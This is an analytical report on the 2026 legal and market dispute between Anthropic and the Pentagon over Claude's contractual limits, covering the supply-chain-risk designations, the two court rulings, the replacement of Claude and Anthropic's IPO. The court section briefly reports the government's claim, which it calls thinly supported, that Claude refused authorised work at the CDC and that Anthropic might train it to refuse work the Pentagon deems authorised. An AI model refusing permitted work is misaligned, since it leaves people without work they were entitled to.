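Michael accused Anthropic of exploiting good-faith negotiations for public relations and of acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic answered that it had long spoken publicly about AI safety and had a constitutional right to do so. Judge Lin accepted this argument. Hegseth had also been arguing his case in public.

A company's public objections are a weak reason to expect sabotage. Announcing them warns the customer, whereas a saboteur would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet. The government can fairly reply that it needs to trust anyone who supplies classified systems, and that a public quarrel damages trust. That would justify choosing another supplier, but the Pentagon could have done that with Anthropic's help and without the designation.

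### The government's interest in Mythos

The administration's later dealings with Anthropic are also hard to reconcile with the memorandum. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which uses its new Mythos model to find and fix security weaknesses in important software. It had briefed senior officials beforehand and later gave government partners access to the model. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, in talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive".

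According to news reports in the court record, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was describing Anthropic's new models as a threat at the time.

One possible explanation is that an agency can test a model for cyber defence on an isolated network, where a hidden flaw would do less harm than in a weapons system. The NSA may also have judged Mythos too useful to ignore, since other countries might soon have similar tools. But the government gave the court no evidence explaining why it wanted to work with a supplier it considered an intolerable risk.

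### Removing Claude and replacing it

The military used Claude in the attack on Iran that began the weekend after Trump's February order, and was still using it in early March. Trump had given the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, although some reports described the continued use as defying the ban. Keeping it in use suggests that officials thought an immediate withdrawal would be worse than relying on the copy they had. That judgement is sensible for a static model, but it is hard to reconcile with Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a war.

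On 26 March, three weeks after the 180-day order, Judge Lin interrupted the removal by temporarily blocking the section 3252 designation and the orders of 27 February. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from moving to other suppliers. The Next Web reports that an appeals court reversed the injunction in April, but that report appears to be mistaken, because the injunction was still in force when Judge Lin issued her final ruling in August. By then the government was arguing that agencies had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. The separate designation under section 4713, however, continued to affect defence contractors. It is unclear how much of Claude the military had removed by the original deadline of 1 September.

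Contractors began to leave Anthropic sooner. They had to certify that they did not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and Lockheed Martin was among the first to distance itself from the company, according to Gamereactor's *Pentagon officially labels Anthropic a supply chain risk "effective immediately"*. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen. Some firms had to re-engineer products that contained Claude or were built with its help.

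To replace Anthropic, the Pentagon turned to the eight firms, including OpenAI and Google, with which it had announced classified agreements by May. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and this proved correct. But the department and its contractors still had to test each new model and fit it into the software their staff used.

### What Anthropic says it lost

Anthropic's largest loss figures are forecasts. It told the court that if the measures stood, it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It also estimated that its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that the company said the blacklisting "has cost" it billions, but the court record lists that sum as a projected loss.

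These estimates are much larger than the $200 million that Anthropic could have earned at most over two years under the July 2025 agreement. Most of the threatened loss would have come from other companies avoiding Claude to protect their own government business.

The evidence is better for some smaller losses. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and investors raised similar concerns.

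The government replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had kept growing. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company for most of that time. Her point is fair, but the growth suggests that the dispute did not drive away most commercial customers. It may have attracted some, since Axios reports that Amodei's refusal brought Claude many new users.

### The position in December 2026

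Judge Lin struck down the section 3252 designation on 27 August, but in early September Michael posted on X that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. On 25 September a divided D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

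Anthropic's request for a rehearing, filed on 13 October, was still pending on 20 November. The company therefore appears to have entered December with the section 4713 designation in force and no new contract with the Pentagon. Its two limits had not changed. Contractors could use Claude in their commercial work but not in their work for the Pentagon.

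## How have the courts judged a developer's refusal?

Two courts have ruled on Anthropic's refusal, and both accept that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. They reached different results on whether the Pentagon may also bar a developer from other companies' defence work. Judge Lin, in California, held that the government had acted illegally and punished Anthropic for criticising it. The D.C. Circuit upheld a similar exclusion under a different statute. In its view, the Pentagon had removed Anthropic because of a contract term, not because of its speech.

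### Why there are two cases

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws on the same day, and the company challenged the two designations in different courts. A company that receives an exclusion notice under section 4713 has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit directly, according to the legal website Lawfare. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged that designation, Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's post on X in a federal trial court in California. It filed both cases on 9 March 2026.

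| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, except that the list adds extracting data and ends with "otherwise manipulate" |
| Products covered | National security systems and important components of them | Information technology more broadly |
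| Warning to the company | None required in advance | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency may postpone in an urgent case |
| Where to challenge it | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |

Under both laws, officials must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Congress passed the older law, section 3252, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks, according to Lawfare. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 4713, which dates from 2018, has broader wording, and the judges disagree mostly about how much broader it is.

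### The March injunction

Judge Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation until she could decide the case. In a passage quoted by Chambers, she called Trump's order "a permanent debarment with absolutely no pre- or post-deprivation process". Debarment bans a firm from government contracts, and the firm normally gets notice and a chance to respond first. She also thought the measures were far broader than the government's stated concern justified. Trump's order, for example, would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website.

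The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April but did not seek an emergency stay. This was a little surprising, since officials had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, but the section 4713 exclusion was still in force and gave them much of what they wanted. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

### Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech?

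Both sides agreed that Judge Lin could decide the case on the written record, as Parloff reported. She did so on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected what it had said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect, but argued that Anthropic had only been taking a position in a contract negotiation, which it said was not protected speech. Judge Lin replied that negotiations can raise matters of great public concern. Anthropic had been discussing how far any government should use advanced AI, which goes well beyond one contract.

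She found direct evidence of the motive in what officials wrote. In a post the day after Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memorandum cited the company's conduct in the press as a reason to distrust it. She also saw little reason to announce the punishment on social media before the formal process had begun, except to make an example of the company.

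The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech, not just that it could have. Its best argument was that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, but officials acted only when he refused their contract term. Judge Lin answered that the two limits had also existed for years without causing alarm. She also pointed to the government's later claim that Anthropic might tamper with its model even under a signed contract, so the refusal to sign cannot fully explain the designation.

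This is a strong reply, but some of her evidence can be read another way. She took the complaint that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the military as a reference to public pressure. Trump's post used the phrase to describe forcing the military to obey the company's "Terms of Service", which sounds more like a complaint about the contract. Officials probably had both the speech and the contract in mind. When motives are mixed, the result can depend on which side has to prove what would have happened otherwise, and here the government had to prove it.

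The government has more freedom to react to speech as an employer or a customer than as a regulator. When it acts in those roles, courts weigh its practical needs against the speaker's rights, using a test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). Judge Lin held that the test did not apply, because a customer who is merely changing suppliers does not forbid thousands of other firms to deal with the old one. She added that Anthropic would have won under the test anyway. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

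### Notice and a chance to reply

The Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee generally requires the government to notify people and hear their side before it takes away something they have a right to. Anthropic had no right to a Pentagon contract, but it had a right to compete for one on equal terms. The government took that right away while publicly labeling the company a danger, and courts treat that combination as a loss of liberty.

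Judge Lin thought a warning would have made a practical difference, because Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to deployed copies. She also saw no urgency, since the Pentagon could hold back any new version of Claude while hearing from the company. There was also no secret to protect, because the government later filed its whole record on the court's public docket.

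She relied heavily on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, had challenged its place on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. The D.C. Circuit held that before listing a company like Hesai, the Pentagon had to show the company its unclassified evidence and let the company respond, unless there was a specific need for haste.

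### Is Anthropic an "adversary"?

Michael claimed in his memorandum that the "operational veto" in Anthropic's terms was enough to meet the definition in section 3252. Judge Lin disagreed because she read the statute as covering covert acts and hacks, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The government argued that a company so hostile in public might turn to sabotage if it didn't get its way. She found nothing in the record to support this, even after giving officials the greatest possible deference on national security. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms.

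The government also argued that its ordinary purchasing powers would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. Judge Lin noted that this reason did not appear in Michael's memorandum. She added that the ordinary debarment rules already bar contractors from giving debarred firms most subcontracts worth more than $45,000. This second answer is weaker than the rest of her reasoning, because the rule she cited exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, and a widely sold AI model may well be one.

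Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees mentioned alternatives such as longer testing of new versions. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote it. The government called these errors harmless, but Judge Lin thought fuller information might have changed Hegseth's mind or led Congress to ask questions.

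The judge also found the designation arbitrary, because the stated reasons looked like a cover for a decision already made. Michael wrote his assessment one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. In an earlier immigration case, the Supreme Court had accepted a decision that officials seemed to favour from the start, but those officials had spent six weeks reconsidering it. Michael's email calling a deal "very close" strengthened her view, though she wrote that she would have reached the same conclusion without it.

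The government did not defend Hegseth's post on X banning "any commercial activity" between Anthropic and military contractors, but argued that nobody should have taken it literally. Judge Lin held that an order from the defence secretary that takes effect immediately has legal force even when it is posted on X. Law firms had already warned contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and the Pentagon could have enforced the ban by quietly not renewing their contracts.

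### What Anthropic lost, and the remedy

Anthropic failed to show that Trump lacked the power to order every agency to stop using its products. It had cited the procurement statutes only in passing, and a president who exceeds a statute does not necessarily violate the Constitution. Judge Lin still found the order unlawful because it was retaliatory. Her ruling leaves open whether a president could order all agencies to drop a supplier for a legitimate reason.

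The court found that nine agencies, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and the State Department, had issued final orders against Anthropic without legal authority. Five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, won on that claim because the record showed they had taken only interim steps. The National Endowment for the Arts won on every claim because it had taken no action.

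The government asked Judge Lin to send the designation back to the Pentagon for a better explanation and leave it in force meanwhile, as the D.C. Circuit had done in *Hesai*. She refused because Hegseth's errors went beyond procedure and because the government had shown no harm from five months under her first injunction. She held that the designation should be set aside and that Anthropic should also receive a permanent injunction, since setting aside a Pentagon decision would not stop other agencies from carrying out Trump's order. She left the exact terms to a separate order and denied the government's request for a seven-day pause. Agencies could still end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

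### The D.C. Circuit's refusal to intervene early

In the other case, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 11 March to suspend the section 4713 exclusion during the litigation. It pointed out that the Pentagon was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while telling contractors that the product was too risky to use. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao denied the request on 8 April.

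The D.C. Circuit judges declined to stay the designation after weighing the likely harm to each side, but did not rule on whether the exclusion was lawful. They set a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports. They agreed to hear the case quickly because they thought Anthropic's challenge had substance (WFMD). In an early sign of how they saw the dispute, their order described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for Hegseth's decision, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

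Outside groups overwhelmingly supported Anthropic. Its supporters included 149 former judges, former service secretaries, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in their personal capacities. TechNet (2026) and three other technology trade groups argued that the Pentagon had not followed the steps in section 4713 and that its contradictory orders burdened the whole industry.

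The only outside brief supporting the government came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. In a later statement, he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ* (Setty, 2026) reported that the government's own brief defended the designation as well within Hegseth's discretion.

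At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The court then asked for further briefs. By early June, Anthropic had the Pentagon's decision on its request for reconsideration. On 24 June the judges added to the case a second petition, which probably challenged that decision. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the docket and gives the final ruling's citation, 192 F.4th 537.

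### Katsas and Henderson on "manipulate"

On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined him and Henderson dissented. Republican presidents nominated all three judges (Trump chose Katsas and Rao, and George H. W. Bush chose Henderson), so the split did not follow party lines.

The central question was what "otherwise manipulate" means in section 4713. Anthropic argued that the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously", give the phrase a hostile meaning too. Judges often read the end of a list this way. For example, a sign that bans "guns, knives and other items" from a courtroom does not ban notebooks. Katsas rejected the argument, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. "Manipulate" appears twice in the definition, and in his view it does not always imply a bad motive. He took it to mean "arrange,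 operate, or control". Anthropic does this to Claude's design when it trains the model to decline certain tasks.

On this reading, the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but did not think they mattered. Henderson would have required the same malicious intent that section 3252 requires, according to Steptoe, and would have struck the exclusion down.

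The wording gives Katsas some support. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" where the older law has "an adversary" and "subvert", which suggests that Congress wanted a broader law. But his definition of "manipulate" covers what every software company does to its own product. OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests. If ordinary training counts, the definition covers almost everyone, and a developer's protection depends on the other requirements, such as the finding that no less intrusive measure would work. Henderson's reading has the advantage of giving effect to the words "sabotage" and "maliciously".

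The majority also largely deferred to officials on those other requirements. It asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department "deems contractually authorized and necessary", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The word "deems" matters to any developer that writes limits into a contract, because it lets the Pentagon's own reading of the contract count towards the risk.

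The evidence for the fear that Anthropic would interfere was fairly thin. It consisted of the commercial model's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and, according to Steptoe's summary, Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would violate its terms. Judge Lin's account of the company's question about an overseas operation is much milder. If both courts were describing the same episode, they understood it very differently. However, the majority needed only a reasonable prediction that Anthropic would interfere, which can rest on less than a finding of fact.

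The majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the Pentagon had acted against the company. It rejected the First Amendment claim because it thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the department considered essential, not for its speech. On due process, it held that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards were enough. It treated the missing steps before the exclusion as harmless, reasoning that they "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision.

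That last point is hard to accept fully. A warning is supposed to give officials a chance to change their minds, and by this reasoning its absence would be harmless whenever an official was already determined. The majority's view makes more sense if Anthropic was excluded for the refusal itself, because it had already explained its refusal to Hegseth in person.

### How both rulings can stand

The two rulings are consistent in how they read the statutes. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusion that section 3252 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. It held only that section 4713 requires less, so the Pentagon can lose under section 3252 and win under section 4713 on much the same facts.

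The courts also judged different actions. Judge Lin considered three measures together: a ban across the federal government, a boycott by private firms and a formal designation. The D.C. Circuit reviewed one formal decision about the Pentagon's own supply chain, which looks much more like a customer choosing its suppliers. Officials could have had a legitimate reason for that decision even if they announced the wider measures out of anger.

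This explanation does not remove the courts' conflict over speech. Hegseth signed both designations on 3 March, and Judge Lin found that the one before her was retaliatory. He is unlikely to have signed one to punish Anthropic's speech and the other only because of the company's contract terms. Judge Lin's view is more persuasive for the period before the lawsuits, because Michael complained about the company's publicity in his memorandum. The D.C. Circuit's view fits the longer history better, since the Pentagon had tolerated Amodei's opinions for years while it was getting the product it wanted.

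Much of the remaining disagreement is over how far judges should trust officials. In Just Security's analysis, courts have good reason to defer if the Pentagon concludes that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive military work, a judgment within its expertise. They have less reason to defer if the record suggests that officials used national security as a pretext for punishing advocacy. The majority treated the exclusion as an operational judgment, while Judge Lin saw the national security rationale as a pretext.

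### What a developer may still do

Suppose another developer sells its model to the Pentagon, the Treasury, and a prime contractor that makes planning software for the Army. The developer refuses a contract clause allowing any lawful use and publishes an article explaining why. Neither court suggested that such a refusal or article is illegal. The Pentagon may end its own contract with the developer, and neither ruling gives the developer a right to keep that contract.

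Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon may also keep the model out of the prime contractor's software if it makes the findings in section 4713 and explains why the developer's control over the model is a risk. It could not order the contractor to stop using the model in products for banks. The Treasury contract could also continue, but every executive agency can use section 4713, so the head of the Treasury could try to make a similar finding.

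The developer would have a stronger retaliation claim if officials publicly attacked the article, as they attacked Anthropic's statements, so careful officials would mention only the contract term. A developer that kept its limits in the contract and trained no related refusals into the model might argue that it had not manipulated anything. That argument is uncertain, because the D.C. Circuit also held that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier for refusing its terms.

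Even for Anthropic, the reach of the exclusion remains unclear. In October, Steptoe noted that the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contractor database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The Pentagon had also suggested that contractors could not have Claude on certain systems even when not using it for defence work. An engineer who uses one computer for both military and civilian projects might then lose Claude for both. Steptoe thinks this restriction may go further than section 4713 allows.

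### Rehearing and appeal

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the statute's notice requirements, that the majority ignored plain evidence of retaliation, and that the ruling conflicts with the court's own due process precedents. Those precedents probably include *Hesai*, since Anthropic had sent the judges a letter about new authority the day after that decision. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reported the company's warning that the ruling leaves US firms open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

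According to Foretek, the government argued in its 18 November opposition that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance for the full court to settle. That is hard to reconcile with a reading of "manipulate" that could apply to every AI supplier. The government's argument is stronger on the evidence, because a full court rarely rehears a case just to reweigh one company's record.

The full court will rehear the case only if a majority of its active judges vote to do so. If they do, they will normally cancel the panel's judgment, but Hegseth's exclusion of Anthropic will stay in force unless they also suspend it. If they refuse, Anthropic will have 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

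The California case could reach the Supreme Court separately. The appeal the Ninth Circuit put on hold concerned only the temporary injunction, which the August judgment has largely overtaken. After that judgment, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). An appeal would put the retaliation question before the Ninth Circuit, which does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit. If the two appeals courts disagreed about why the government acted against Anthropic, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to intervene.

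## Why do a developer's conditions hold or give way inside the market?

A developer's limit holds in the market as long as the buyer would lose more by changing supplier than it would gain from the forbidden use. Claude was hard to replace, which gave Anthropic time, but the Pentagon replaced it in a little over seven months rather than accept Anthropic's limits. Anthropic could keep refusing because the contract was tiny compared with its other sales. Staff at OpenAI and Google protested against similar deals and may have helped change some of the wording, but both companies signed.

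### When does a buyer switch?

Suppose a military office uses a model under a contract that forbids one use. All the figures in this example are invented. The office values the forbidden use at $10 million a year and plans four years ahead, so the use is worth $40 million to it. A rival offers a model without the limit. Moving to the rival costs money once, for security tests, new software and training, and a worse model would also cost the office something every year. The office gains by switching if

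*vT > S + qT*

Here *v* is the yearly value of the forbidden use, *T* is the number of years, *S* is the one-off cost of switching and *q* is the yearly loss from using a worse model.

| Situation | Switching cost (*S*) | Yearly loss (*q*) | Net gain from switching | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's model is equally good | $25m | $0 | $15m | Switch |
| Equally good, but the office has built its software around the first model | $60m | $0 | −$20m | Accept the limit |
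| Rival's model is worse | $25m | $5m | −$5m | Accept the limit |
| Equally good, and the office has already tested and installed it | $5m | $0 | $35m | Switch |

A buyer that keeps a second model ready therefore weakens the first developer's limits, because switching costs it less. The office would leave over any forbidden use worth more than $1.25 million a year if switching cost $5 million, but the use would have to be worth more than $15 million a year if switching cost $60 million.

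With more suppliers, it is also more likely that at least one will drop the limit. If each rival independently has a 70% chance of insisting on it, an office with one rival to approach has a 30% chance of finding a model without the limit. The chance rises to 66% with three rivals and 94% with eight. The Pentagon had announced classified agreements with eight firms by May. Real developers watch each other, so their choices are not independent. A firm that sees the government punish a competitor for its limits may be quicker to give up its own.

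The office could use both suppliers, keeping the first model for permitted work and installing the rival's only for the forbidden use, at a cost of perhaps $8 million. That would leave it $32 million better off, compared with $15 million if it moved everything to the rival. The first developer would keep its contract and its limit, but the office would still do the forbidden work with the rival's model.

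The Pentagon did not settle for that arrangement with Anthropic, which suggests that it cared about more than the value of the two uses. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Michael's view that no single private company should hold "the rules and the policies of the United States military". A buyer that wants to establish this principle will pay more to switch suppliers than the forbidden use is worth.

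Michael has also described the forbidden uses very broadly. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Anthropic's public policy does rule these out, but the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed only about the company's two limits, and the uses those limits forbid were probably worth much less to the military than his description implies.

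### How hard was Claude to replace?

In March 2026 the Pentagon's move away from Claude looked slow and expensive. Military users and contractors quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) thought Claude was better than the alternatives, and one contractor said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Others delayed switching because they expected the Pentagon and Anthropic to settle. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

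Palantir's Maven Smart System, the military's main platform for intelligence and targeting, had prompts and automated workflows that relied on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to a source in CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, Palantir would have to switch to another model and rebuild parts of the platform.

By September, Michael was saying that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael had led the fight with Anthropic, so he had a motive to say this. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems.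 But the official blamed the Pentagon's platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the model to their email, so the remark is weak evidence of which model is better.

The department announced in early October that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. People familiar with the work told the BBC that staff were still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). They described Claude as embedded in Maven. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement, although some of this use may have been part of the 10% that had not yet moved.

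Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon had no operational impact. He named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google among the replacements, as well as Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells customers the ability to switch models, so his claim also promotes its product. Toh and Mullins doubted in late October that the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but the reports of difficulty they cite date from March.

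Seven months is well short of Saunders's estimate. The Pentagon had unusual advantages, including a direct order from the defence secretary and several large rivals of Anthropic eager for the work. A smaller agency might well have needed longer. Nobody has published what the move cost or compared the new models with Claude on the same military tasks, so the move may have been expensive, or left Anthropic's former customers with worse models, without outsiders knowing.

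Palantir was harder to replace than any of the models inside its software because it owns the Maven platform, which holds the military's data and the tools for working with that data. This gives Palantir more power to insist on a condition than a model developer has, but it is not publicly known to have asked for Anthropic's two limits.

Michael said that, whatever the merits of the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model. If the department now keeps several models installed, the next developer that insists on a limit will be in the position described in the table's last row.

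### Staff letters and resignations in 2026

Employees can press a company to keep a limit, because a developer depends on people who are hard to hire. *The New York Times* reported that in late February more than 100 Google employees who worked on AI wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for limits like Anthropic's. An open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to jointly refuse the Pentagon's demands. By 27 February more than 300 people at Google and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed it, and hundreds more signed later. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of 27 February.

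OpenAI tightened its surveillance wording three days later. Pressure from staff was not the only possible reason, because customers had also reacted. Many people deleted the ChatGPT app that weekend, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned on 7 March. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. OpenAI has not announced any further change to the contract since her resignation.

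In late April about 600 Google employees asked Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. News of Google's classified agreement came out within days. Activist groups with members at Amazon and Microsoft had made similar demands in February, and both companies also reached classified agreements.

The 2018 Google letter did much better than the April 2026 letter, and it had much more support. About one in 28 Google employees signed it, compared with about one in 300 in 2026. Many of the 2026 signers worked at Google DeepMind, where each departure would hurt the company more, but few publicly threatened to resign. By then, Google could also see that its main competitors had accepted similar terms, so refusing would have cost it business without keeping AI out of classified work.

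Staff pressure seems to work best on wording that a company can change without losing much business. OpenAI could add a sentence about purchased data and keep its contract, but Google's employees were asking the company to give up a whole line of business it had spent years rebuilding.

### Revenue, investors and share sales

Anthropic's refusal put little direct revenue at risk. Its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon would have brought in at most about $50 million in six months. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, so the agreement would have been about 0.3% of that. A small firm whose main customer was the Pentagon could hardly have made the same choice.

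The designation threatened a much larger sum by driving away contractors. TechNet and the other trade groups pointed out that procurement rules apply an exclusion to anything a contractor uses to perform the contract, even if it is not part of what the contractor delivers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that most of Anthropic's reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months came from an accounting revaluation of notes as the company's shares rose in value. The loss therefore makes Anthropic look weaker than it was. He puts its cash at $131 billion, but he also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, and Anthropic will need very fast growth to pay for them.

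One of those commitments is to a rival, SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. Anthropic has agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms that run into 2029. SpaceXAI also supplies the Pentagon, reportedly on any-lawful-purpose terms, and is one of the firms that gained from Anthropic's exclusion. Anthropic would struggle to replace the computing power SpaceXAI provides, but there is no evidence that SpaceXAI has used this position to influence Anthropic's military policy.

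Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public while the government was excluding it, and submitted a confidential draft of its registration papers on 1 June. Its prospectus warned that government attitudes might hurt its relations with customers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also lists the Pentagon among the risks the prospectus described. The company still raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, the largest sum from any stock market listing so far, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports.

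The shares sold at $83, opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. They had fallen to about $87 before trading opened the next morning, when Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. His remark may have hurt the price, but it repeated what investors already knew, and the shares had been falling since they first opened.

Other developers may weigh the same risk differently. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that OpenAI said in June it had also filed confidentially for a share sale but had not decided on a date. A company preparing to sell shares has a reason to avoid a long fight with the government. But Anthropic's listing shows that such a fight doesn't rule out a successful sale, at least for a company growing as fast as Anthropic was.

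### What the ownership structures can do

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their boards can turn down a profitable military contract but are not required to. Anthropic's board could justify its refusal as protecting the public, and OpenAI's could justify its agreement as helping a democracy defend itself.

Few people could challenge either decision. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to weigh the public benefit, and in a listed company they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A person the military tracked with the company's model could not sue under this law. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, thinks the public benefit form is useful when a buyer offers so much money that directors of an ordinary company would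 feel bound to accept. Experts cited in the same article think the form leaves a company wide freedom to decide what counts as a benefit.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust owns a single special share that lets it elect and remove certain directors. It cannot cancel a contract or dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. If the trustees objected to a military contract, they would have to choose directors who would vote against it.

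The trust could obstruct a decision to drop the military limits but probably could not stop it if the founders were united. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects only three of the seven directors outright, although many accounts, including KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, describe it as controlling a majority of the board. Shareholders elect another three, and the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes in those elections. The trust nominates the last director, who may have to break ties, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment, and the founders are likely to control that committee.

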